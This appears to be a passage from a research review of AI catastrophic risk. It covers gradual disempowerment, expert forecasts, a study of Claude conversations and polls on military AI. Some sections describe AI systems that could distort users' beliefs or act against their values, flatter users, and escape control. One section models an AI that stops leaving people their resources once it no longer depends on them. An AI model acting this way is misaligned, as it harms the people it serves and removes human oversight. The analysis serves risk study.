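The argument relies on very broad AI abilities. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because of "machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", including art and companionship, which is close to the definition of AGI. A collection of specialised services like Drexler's might supply the same range without anyone having planned the result. But in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reader, compared the scenario to a "slow takeoff", in which AGI or even superintelligence might still be only a few years away.

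Partial automation would probably leave people with influence over the economy. Suppose making a product takes 20 steps and AI can do 19 of them. The people who do the last step can still stop production by going on strike, and their pay may rise as the other steps get cheaper. They lose this power only when AI can do their step too. Human influence might therefore last through decades of automation and then disappear within a few years. Less advanced AI might be enough for a government to stop depending on its citizens' consent, because surveillance and operating armed drones are narrower tasks than running an economy. In that case, a human ruler would still have power.

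### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, turned this last point into a general objection in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He argued that if wages disappear, the income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. For example, if wages are now 60% of a country's income and profits and rents are 40%, complete automation would raise the share of profits and rents to 100%. People could still receive all of the income, but most of it might go to a small fraction of them. The owners would decide what to buy, including which culture to pay for, and could ask AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control.

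Davidson also found it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would lose their power if AI did what they wanted, since they would be few enough to negotiate with one another. He guessed that if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment, so that AI systems had the aims people intended, everyone losing power would be about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

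One reply is that legal ownership does not guarantee control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he cannot decide how it is spent. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them, and culture partly shapes what owners want. But British history also supports Davidson, because kings noticed when they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded.

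Davidson then tried to build a better version of the scenario himself. In a world with about 20 leading AI companies, customers might prefer systems that flattered them and helped them get ahead of others. Those who insisted on truthful AI would use AI less and lose influence, and everyone else would adopt beliefs that justified their behavior. The AI systems would not seek power, but they would not properly serve anyone's interests either. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but doubted that AI would stay half-aligned for long, because people would also have millions of AI systems working on alignment.

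Ownership would offer less protection against AI systems with goals of their own. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formal argument about bargaining between people and such systems. The AI gains from trading with people only while it depends on them. Roughly, people can count on keeping the resources they need only while

AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > share of resources people need

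Suppose people need 5% of all resources, and an AI that took them would lose 4% of what it wants by losing human cooperation and another 3% through conflict. The AI does better by leaving people their 5%. If it stops depending on people, it would lose only the 3%, so it no longer has a reason to leave them their share. A larger economy would reduce the share that people need, but that helps only while the AI still has something to lose. The argument assumes capable agents that always want more resources, so it is closer to the standard case for loss of control than to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario.

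### Could people resist or reverse it?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe a public that barely reacts. In their scenarios each harm makes the next one worse, but people who feel threatened organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Jedlička also expected the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds, which would make a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

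Jedlička's examples show how much the timing of resistance matters. The writers had power because the studios still needed them, and they would have had much less if AI could already write scripts that audiences liked as much. The textile workers delayed the machines only briefly. Differences between countries may help less than he hoped, because a country that protects human jobs could come under military or economic pressure from one that does not.

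Davidson thought much of the work on this problem could wait, since people would understand a slow change better once it had begun and could use AI to help them respond. But they would first have to notice the change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go undetected until people had already given up their authority, and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which takes AGI as its premise, adds that governments may keep rescuing industries in visible trouble while neglecting the slower decline in people's economic role. Climate policy is a discouraging precedent, because global emissions kept rising for decades after governments agreed there was a problem.

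Even a permanent change might not be an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts survivors as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. Letting AI make decisions does not qualify if people can still overrule it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks but they may live well, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

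Absolute disempowerment would clearly be existential if it were permanent. Relative disempowerment is harder to judge, because the answer depends on what one values. Davidson thought handing control to well-aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Someone who considers self-government an essential part of humanity's potential would disagree, even if people lived comfortably.

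### Evidence from conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for early signs of disempowerment among individual users. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

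Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But a rate of one in 2,000 would still mean 50,000 conversations a day on a service that handled 100 million. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude to write their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Some later regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

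Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe cases became more common among conversations on which users had submitted feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, and the kinds of people who gave feedback may have changed. Users gave the moderate or severe conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. That fits Davidson's scenario, in which customers choose AI that pleases them over AI that serves their interests. It also suggests that companies could make the problem worse by training models on users' ratings.

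The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards. It also provides little evidence about whether institutions still need people. How much someone relies on Claude, for example to write love letters, doesn't determine whether they keep their job, vote and pension. To test the larger claim, researchers would need to follow changes in the economy and government over many years. Kulveit and colleagues proposed some measures for this, including AI's share of economic output.

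## What expert forecasts say about where the risk lies

Measures like these would take years to show a trend and would cover only one route to catastrophe. To compare the routes now, researchers have to ask experts for probabilities. Two recent projects are directly relevant to JASON's claim. One compares the danger from slow AI progress with the danger from rapid progress, and the other compares 24 kinds of risk.

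### The forecasting panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same group of 339 experts about AI since June 2025, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). At the start, 119 of them worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry and 68 were economists. The institute also surveys members of the public and *superforecasters*, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

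Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, or over 820 million of 8.2 billion people. No war has killed nearly that many, but up to nine in ten people would survive, so the question is about a global catastrophe rather than an existential one.

Participants gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe:

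| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed 10% of humanity.

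That reason is about speed, and narrow tools that improved very quickly would also leave people short of time. In the rapid scenario, everything improves at once, including hacking, biological design, weapons and AI research. The fivefold difference by 2100 therefore does not isolate the effect of general intelligence.

The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. If the 2% AI risk in the slow scenario is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7 percentage points for other causes. In the rapid scenario, other causes account for 5 points. The experts seem to have thought that the risk from other causes would be about the same however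 fast AI advanced.

This seems odd, since AI could make a nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, or help prevent one. Many of them may have counted a war or pandemic that AI helped start as an AI catastrophe. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming part of every path to disaster, while those who gave it a small share treated the other paths as serious risks in their own right. The 67% figure therefore depends partly on how people would classify a nuclear war started by a mistaken AI warning.

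### What they expected of smaller disasters

The institute also asked about a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and members of the public 35%.

Participants most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. None of these requires AGI, since even a faulty program that controls a power grid can kill 50 people.

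The experts expected cybercrime losses to grow substantially even without rapid AI progress. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI advances slowly and $70 billion if it advances rapidly, so about half of the increase forecast under rapid progress would occur even under slow progress. Forecasts of political harm seemed to depend more on the speed of progress. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median forecast was little change.

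### How much of the risk falls in the rapid case

To see where the risk of a great catastrophe lies, one also needs the probability of rapid progress. Call it p, and suppose for the moment that slow progress is the only alternative. In percent, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is then

total risk = 10p + 2(1 − p)

If p is 0.3, the total is 4.4%, with 3.0 percentage points from the rapid case and 1.4 from the slow one. The two cases contribute equally when 10p = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 1/6.

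| Probability of rapid progress | Total risk by 2100 | Points from the rapid case | Rapid case's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.0 | 36% |
| 1 in 6 | 3.3% | 1.7 | 50% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 3.0 | 68% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 5.0 | 83% |

Anyone who thinks rapid progress has more than a one-in-six chance should therefore expect most of the risk to come from that case. But a policy that guaranteed slow progress would reduce the total risk by less than the rapid case's share, because slow progress is dangerous too. If rapid progress has a 30% chance, the policy would cut the risk from 4.4% to 2%, a reduction of 55%.

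These sums are only a rough guide, because medians do not combine in this way. If three experts answered 1%, 10% and 60%, their median would be 10% but their mean would be nearly 24%. The experts who think rapid progress is likely may also be those who think it most dangerous. If so, the rapid case matters more than the table suggests.

Leaving out the moderate scenario is a bigger problem. The institute included one when it first used its scenarios in 2025. The average expert then predicted that, at the end of 2030, 28% of the panel would choose the slow scenario as the best description of events and 23% the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. These are predicted votes, not probabilities, a distinction the institute added to its report after readers complained. If one treats them as probabilities anyway and guesses that the moderate scenario carries a 5% risk, the total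 risk is 5.3%. The rapid scenario contributes 2.3 points of that, or 43%, so it no longer accounts for most of the risk.

The slow scenario may also be less likely now. In the 2025 version, AI would still rarely find new solutions to difficult problems in 2030. OpenAI's Millennium Prize solution in September 2026 makes that hard to defend for mathematics, although the scenario also covered robots, cars and novels.

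### Rapid progress is not the same as AGI

The rapid case's share of the risk is not the same as AGI's share, as the panel's dates for AGI show. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all.

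A world in which AI advances slowly until 2030 could still have AGI for half the century. Some of the 2% risk in the slow case presumably comes from AGI that arrives late, and some of the 10% risk in the rapid case comes from better narrow tools. These errors work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the forecasts which is larger.

Neither scenario specifies who makes the progress. A company trying only to sell a better programming assistant could bring about the rapid scenario as easily as a laboratory with AGI in its charter. The panel's forecasts therefore support part of JASON's view, that the worst outcomes go with very capable AI, but do not support tracing the danger to a small area of research.

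### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison by type of risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

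For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Does it need general ability? |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | For some of them, such as political strategy; less so for designing weapons |
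| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | No, although general models help attackers |
| Centralised power | 18.0% | Not necessarily, since surveillance is narrow |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | No, but it can hasten unsafe general AI |
| False information | 12.8% | No |

The order means little, because the average severities ran only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. AI that pursues goals nobody intended, the risk closest to JASON's idea of a machine that turns on people, was not in the top five, though the experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophic harm. When the experts could choose any three of the 24 risks as their main concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but no more than 27% of them chose any single risk.

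This evidence suggests that specialists worry about a wide range of AI risks, not mainly about AGI. But the study sets the threshold for "catastrophic" far below extinction, at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion in damage without threatening human survival. During pilot tests, the researchers had to raise the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

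The probabilities also shouldn't be combined, because the 18 risks are not independent. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures for this reason. If each risk had a 10% chance, treating them as independent would give a misleading 85% chance (1 − 0.9^18) of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

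The Delphi study's estimates for individual categories are high compared with the forecasting panel's. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance of an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, from all causes combined. The Delphi experts gave over 20% to a single category by 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. The gap may be partly due to intangible harms, which only the Delphi study counted, and is probably also partly due to asking specialists about their own fields. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be especially worried, and that their participants had no record of accurate forecasting.

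### The warning from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone this decade. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two senior colleagues supported him the same night, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its research on supervising very capable AI, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, who had predicted in 2016 that ordinary machine learning might produce AGI, warned of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" in which most people could die. The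 Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that Geoffrey Hinton thought a 10% risk of extinction was not unreasonable.

Hubinger's estimate is far above the forecasting panel's. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's experts estimated only a 5% chance by 2050 of a disaster that most people would survive.

Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council had described this process, in which each AI designs a better one. Coxon expected superintelligent systems to be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. He was describing people losing control of a system with very broad abilities, the kind of danger JASON had in mind.

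But if the people who have warned about this risk are right, it comes from the largest and best-funded part of the AI industry, working with its normal methods, rather than from a specialist field. Fortune (2026) quoted Coxon asking his colleagues whether they wanted to "kick off a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". Companies already use RL, or reinforcement learning, to improve programming assistants. Earlier, in July, about 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

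### The doubters

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, said he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans. The Delphi study's threshold is likewise a serious harm short of extinction. The September posts gave probabilities and a general mechanism but did not describe how the last survivors would die, so they did not answer his objection. The most likely route to extinction is still an escaped system that keeps attacking the survivors.

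Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied for the department on September 10. He oversees research and engineering, the part of the department that sponsored JASON's study. He told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" and described Coxon's message as "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He thought the free market, industry cooperation and work with government could reduce the potential harms.

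JASON had at least offered an argument about the state of research. In his quoted remarks, Michael grouped extinction with unemployment and opposition to data centres, and did not address self-improvement. Market pressure is also a strange remedy for a danger that the people warning of it blame on competition. Still, he was right that a post's popularity is not evidence that its claims are true.

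Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected from the opposite political direction. She argued that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI war machines while executives get rich. This may be true of the public debate, but a warning can distract people and still be correct.

### Incentives and selection

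Nearly everyone in this dispute had something to gain. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics said frightening talk made its products seem powerful and encouraged rules that would favour established companies. Michael had led the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic and was responsible for getting the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

The charge of hype doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. The warning didn't obviously help his former employer either. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded that the share sale wait until someone had investigated the claims.

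Selection bias is harder to dismiss than greed as an explanation for experts' worry. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely than others to take a job in alignment, so alignment researchers will report a lot of worry in surveys even if AI is safe. Marks' remark about senior staff may hold because they know more about unreleased models, or because they were already concerned and joined early for that reason. Selection bias also affects any survey that relies on volunteers, including the one of national security professionals.

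In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% in most versions of the question and 10% in one. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that he had declined to take part because many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

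AI Impacts' *FAQ* replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is a good defence against the charge that worried researchers were more likely to reply, but a weaker one against Dietterich, because the way a question is asked probably has the most influence on people who have hardly thought about it. In another study, members of the public gave human extinction by 2100 a median chance of 5% when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when asked for odds of "1 in X" with examples such as being struck by lightning.

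The 2023 survey, like the one reported in 2014, contradicts JASON's statement about most computer scientists. It provides little evidence on the panel's other point because its questions covered advanced AI as a whole, without separating AGI from narrower systems.

### The forecasters' record

Discussion has not brought the two sides much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

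Forecasters' past accuracy does not yet show whose estimates of existential risk to believe. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events related to AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Individual participants were no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change. Those who did better on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than the rest.

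The forecasters consistently underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. It reached that standard in July 2025. Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year the best model would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

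In the calculation above, this record is a reason to raise p, the probability of rapid progress. Doubling p from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the total risk from 4.4% to 6.8%, and the rapid case's share of that risk from 68% to 88%. The record is not a reason to change the 10% and the 2%, which are estimates of how often very capable AI leads to mass death. There are no cases to check those estimates against.

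## What the public thinks of military AI, and why experts may differ

Pollsters who study military AI mostly ask people what should happen, whereas the forecasters were predicting what will happen. The pollsters' answers have some legal standing because the Martens Clause, part of the additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions, makes the public conscience a consideration in what armies may do. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have therefore cited polls as evidence. *How to Engage the Public* (2015) warned that the design of many such polls could bias the answers. For example, some polls asked only about particular applications and not about the features that made the technology new.

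### Six uses in nine countries

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked about a wider range of uses. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users for them, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between January 28 and March 2, 2026. People rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The table gives average ratings for four of the countries. The first three uses do not directly involve lethal force, and the last three do. Within each group, the machine takes over more of the decision with each row.

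| Use of AI | UK | Germany | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
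| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

Jungherr and colleagues measured public support for six military uses of AI in nine countries, on a scale from 1 to 7. The midpoint of that scale is 4, although they give it as 3.5. Average support was above 4 in 53 of the 54 cases. The exception was British support for a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units by itself, which was the least popular use in every country. The gap in support between lethal and non-lethal uses was widest in Europe and smaller in China and Taiwan, where overall support was highest.

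These averages probably make public opinion of military AI look slightly more favorable than it is. People could answer that they were unable to assess a use, and in France 28.5% said so about all six, compared with 6.6% in China. People who gave no ratings were more often women, older or less educated. They were also more likely to object on principle to machines that kill, so the averages leave out some of the strongest opponents.

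Some answers in the same survey are hard to reconcile. Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines must never decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control, yet they gave 4.31 to a system that destroys enemy units with no human involved. The wording may explain much of this, since the second question describes a defence system and does not mention killing people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people's moral objections would have been more strongly linked to their answers if the question had described an attacking weapon. The ranking of the six uses is therefore better evidence than the exact level of support for any one of them.

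### What goes with support

The researchers then estimated how a person's average rating of the six uses changes with each of their other attitudes, when the rest stay the same. With every attitude on a seven-point scale, the main part of their model is

support = constant + 0.45B + 0.17H + 0.10R + 0.10C − 0.01M

Here B is how much the person thinks AI benefits society, H is how willing they are to see their country use force, and R is how dangerous they think AI is. C is their confidence in international rules and institutions, and M is their moral objection to machines that kill without human control. The full model also includes trust in major powers, age, sex and education.

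If two people differ only in their view of AI's benefits, one scoring 3 and the other 6, the model predicts that their support for military AI will differ by 1.35 points. A three-point difference in willingness to use force predicts a difference of about half a point. The four questions about benefits concern economic growth, government planning, communication between parties and voters, and help with threats to humanity. None of them mentions weapons.

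The moral objection was almost unrelated to support for the six uses as a whole. When Jungherr and colleagues looked only at the system that kills by itself, the objection predicted lower support, but much less strongly than belief in AI's benefits predicted higher support. People who reject such a system do not usually object to using AI for satellite images or evacuation routes.

The positive figure for R contradicts the researchers' prediction that people who thought AI dangerous would oppose its military use. Those people were slightly more supportive. The researchers suggest that people who consider AI powerful and dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does, or that a high risk score may simply mean that someone thinks AI is important.

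A third possibility is that some people give high ratings to almost any statement. This would also explain why people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive, when the researchers had predicted they would be less so. In Taiwan, the average respondent agreed both that the country should do everything it can to prevent attacks, including using military force (5.31), and that military force is never justified (5.48). Ipsos removed people who rushed through the questions giving identical answers, but that would not catch people with a milder tendency to agree. Because all these attitudes were measured in a single survey, the results cannot show which of them cause the others.

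Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, though support was linked to local concerns in some of them. People who distrusted Russia were a little more supportive in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, as were people who trusted the United States in Britain and the United States.

### American polls in 2025 and 2026

American pollsters have more often asked people to take a side, and small changes in the question have changed the answers a lot. In a Gallup poll reported in Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 39% favoured the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, and 48% were opposed. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed.

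Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. Strong support for AI weapons rose from 12% to 25% if other nations were building them. The headline names China, but Vigers and Lall refer only to other nations, so the result does not show that China in particular changed people's minds.

In February 2026, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Only 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Another 49% would research them without deploying them, and 13%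 opposed even the research.

Morning Consult asked again between March 6 and 8, this time for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The exact questions are in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026):

- 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should "involve meaningful human judgment", and 11% disagreed.
- 73% supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI system "can take a life", and 13% opposed this.
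- 29% agreed that AI weapons should ever be allowed "to decide on their own" when to kill in war, and 57% disagreed.

The last two results do not fit together well. Of the 2,200 people in the poll, 632 would sometimes let AI weapons decide, but only 285 opposed a rule requiring human approval. So at least 347 people, or about one in six, accepted that AI weapons could sometimes decide but did not oppose a rule against it. The mismatch may be partly due to the question about AI weapons, which called for a yes or no but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It also suggests that many people had not settled on an opinion.

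The choice of verb may also affect responses. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 51% opposed the military using AI to "select military targets" and 36% supported it. Americans in the nine-country survey gave a fairly favourable 4.85 to AI that identifies "potential targets for future air strikes". People may object more to "select" because it seems to give AI the decision, which identifying a potential target leaves to someone else. The two surveys also used different methods and scales, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

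Opinion on the Anthropic dispute followed party lines much more closely than opinion on human control did. In ITIF's poll, 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision. Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described both sides of the dispute to 1,541 registered voters. 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Democrats favoured the company by 78% to 4%, and Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Because the question named a member of the administration, many voters may have answered according to their view of the administration. In February, 56% of respondents told Morning Consult that they had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

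### Who is more worried?

The available comparisons do not support the common assumption that the public is frightened of military AI and that experts are calmer because they understand it. Researchers have rarely asked both groups the same question at the same time, so the table can show only rough differences.

| Subject | American public | Experts | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | 13% opposed any research (2026) | 58% of AI researchers strongly opposed other researchers working on them (2019) | AI researchers |
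| Human approval before a machine kills | 73% would require it (2026) | 56% of national security professionals would prohibit lethal weapons that act without it (2026) | Perhaps the public |
| An AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 35% chance | 62% chance, according to the forecasting panel's median expert | Experts |
| Competition with China over AI (importance from 0 to 3) | 2.52 (2018) | 1.77 for AI researchers (2019) | The public |
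| Human extinction | 73% concerned (2026) | 5% or 10% chance, according to AI researchers' median answers (2023) | Unclear |

The 2019 figures come from Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and compared the answers with those from a 2018 survey of the American public. The researchers distinguished between military uses much as the public does. Of those surveyed, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

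Experts' views on lethal force vary by field. AI researchers were more opposed to autonomous weapons than the public was. National security professionals were probably less opposed, though nearly all of them wanted a human to decide on any use of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, with nearly 40% of all respondents strongly opposed, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Carpenter, 2016) reports that a majority of the military personnel in her survey were also opposed. People with more education and those who followed the news most closely were more opposed than others.

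The forecasting panel's experts were more worried about accidents than the public was. In the earlier surveys, AI researchers also considered it slightly more important than the public did to prevent critical failures of AI systems. But they considered value alignment, which Zhang and colleagues defined as making systems safe, trustworthy and consistent with human values, much less important than the public did. So in 2019 the public was closer than the researchers to the concern that later dominated the argument about extinction.

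We cannot say whether the public or experts worry more about extinction itself. In September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning about AI, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This figure measures concern, not probability. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction could reasonably be more concerned than someone who sees a 10% chance two centuries from now. The public's own probability estimates are little help because they vary so much with the format of the question.

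Quinnipiac's next result is more useful for judging JASON's claim that the alarm about AI comes from the idea of AGI. Asked which worried them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, did report that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But the larger group in Quinnipiac's poll was more worried about misuse, which does not require AGI. The specialists in the Delphi study and the national security professionals also ranked misuse first.

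### The word "autonomous" and science fiction

JASON's members suspected that the phrase "autonomous weapons" confused the public by suggesting that the machines had a will of their own. If they were right, people might be objecting to robots that choose their own enemies, while the Pentagon uses the phrase to mean missiles with good software.

The least popular item in the nine-country survey describes a system that works without human intervention, but does not use the word "autonomous". The objection therefore does not depend on a misunderstanding of that word. The word could still affect how many people object, because a poll that asks about "autonomous weapons" without explaining them leaves each person to imagine a different machine.

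The nickname "killer robots" seems to affect public opinion less than its critics have supposed. Carpenter found no difference between the answers of people who read about "killer robots" and those of people who read about "fully autonomous weapons". Calling the movement against them the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, rather than a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons, also made no difference. She concluded that people find the weapons frightening whatever they are called. Journalists, however, did seem to respond to the nickname.

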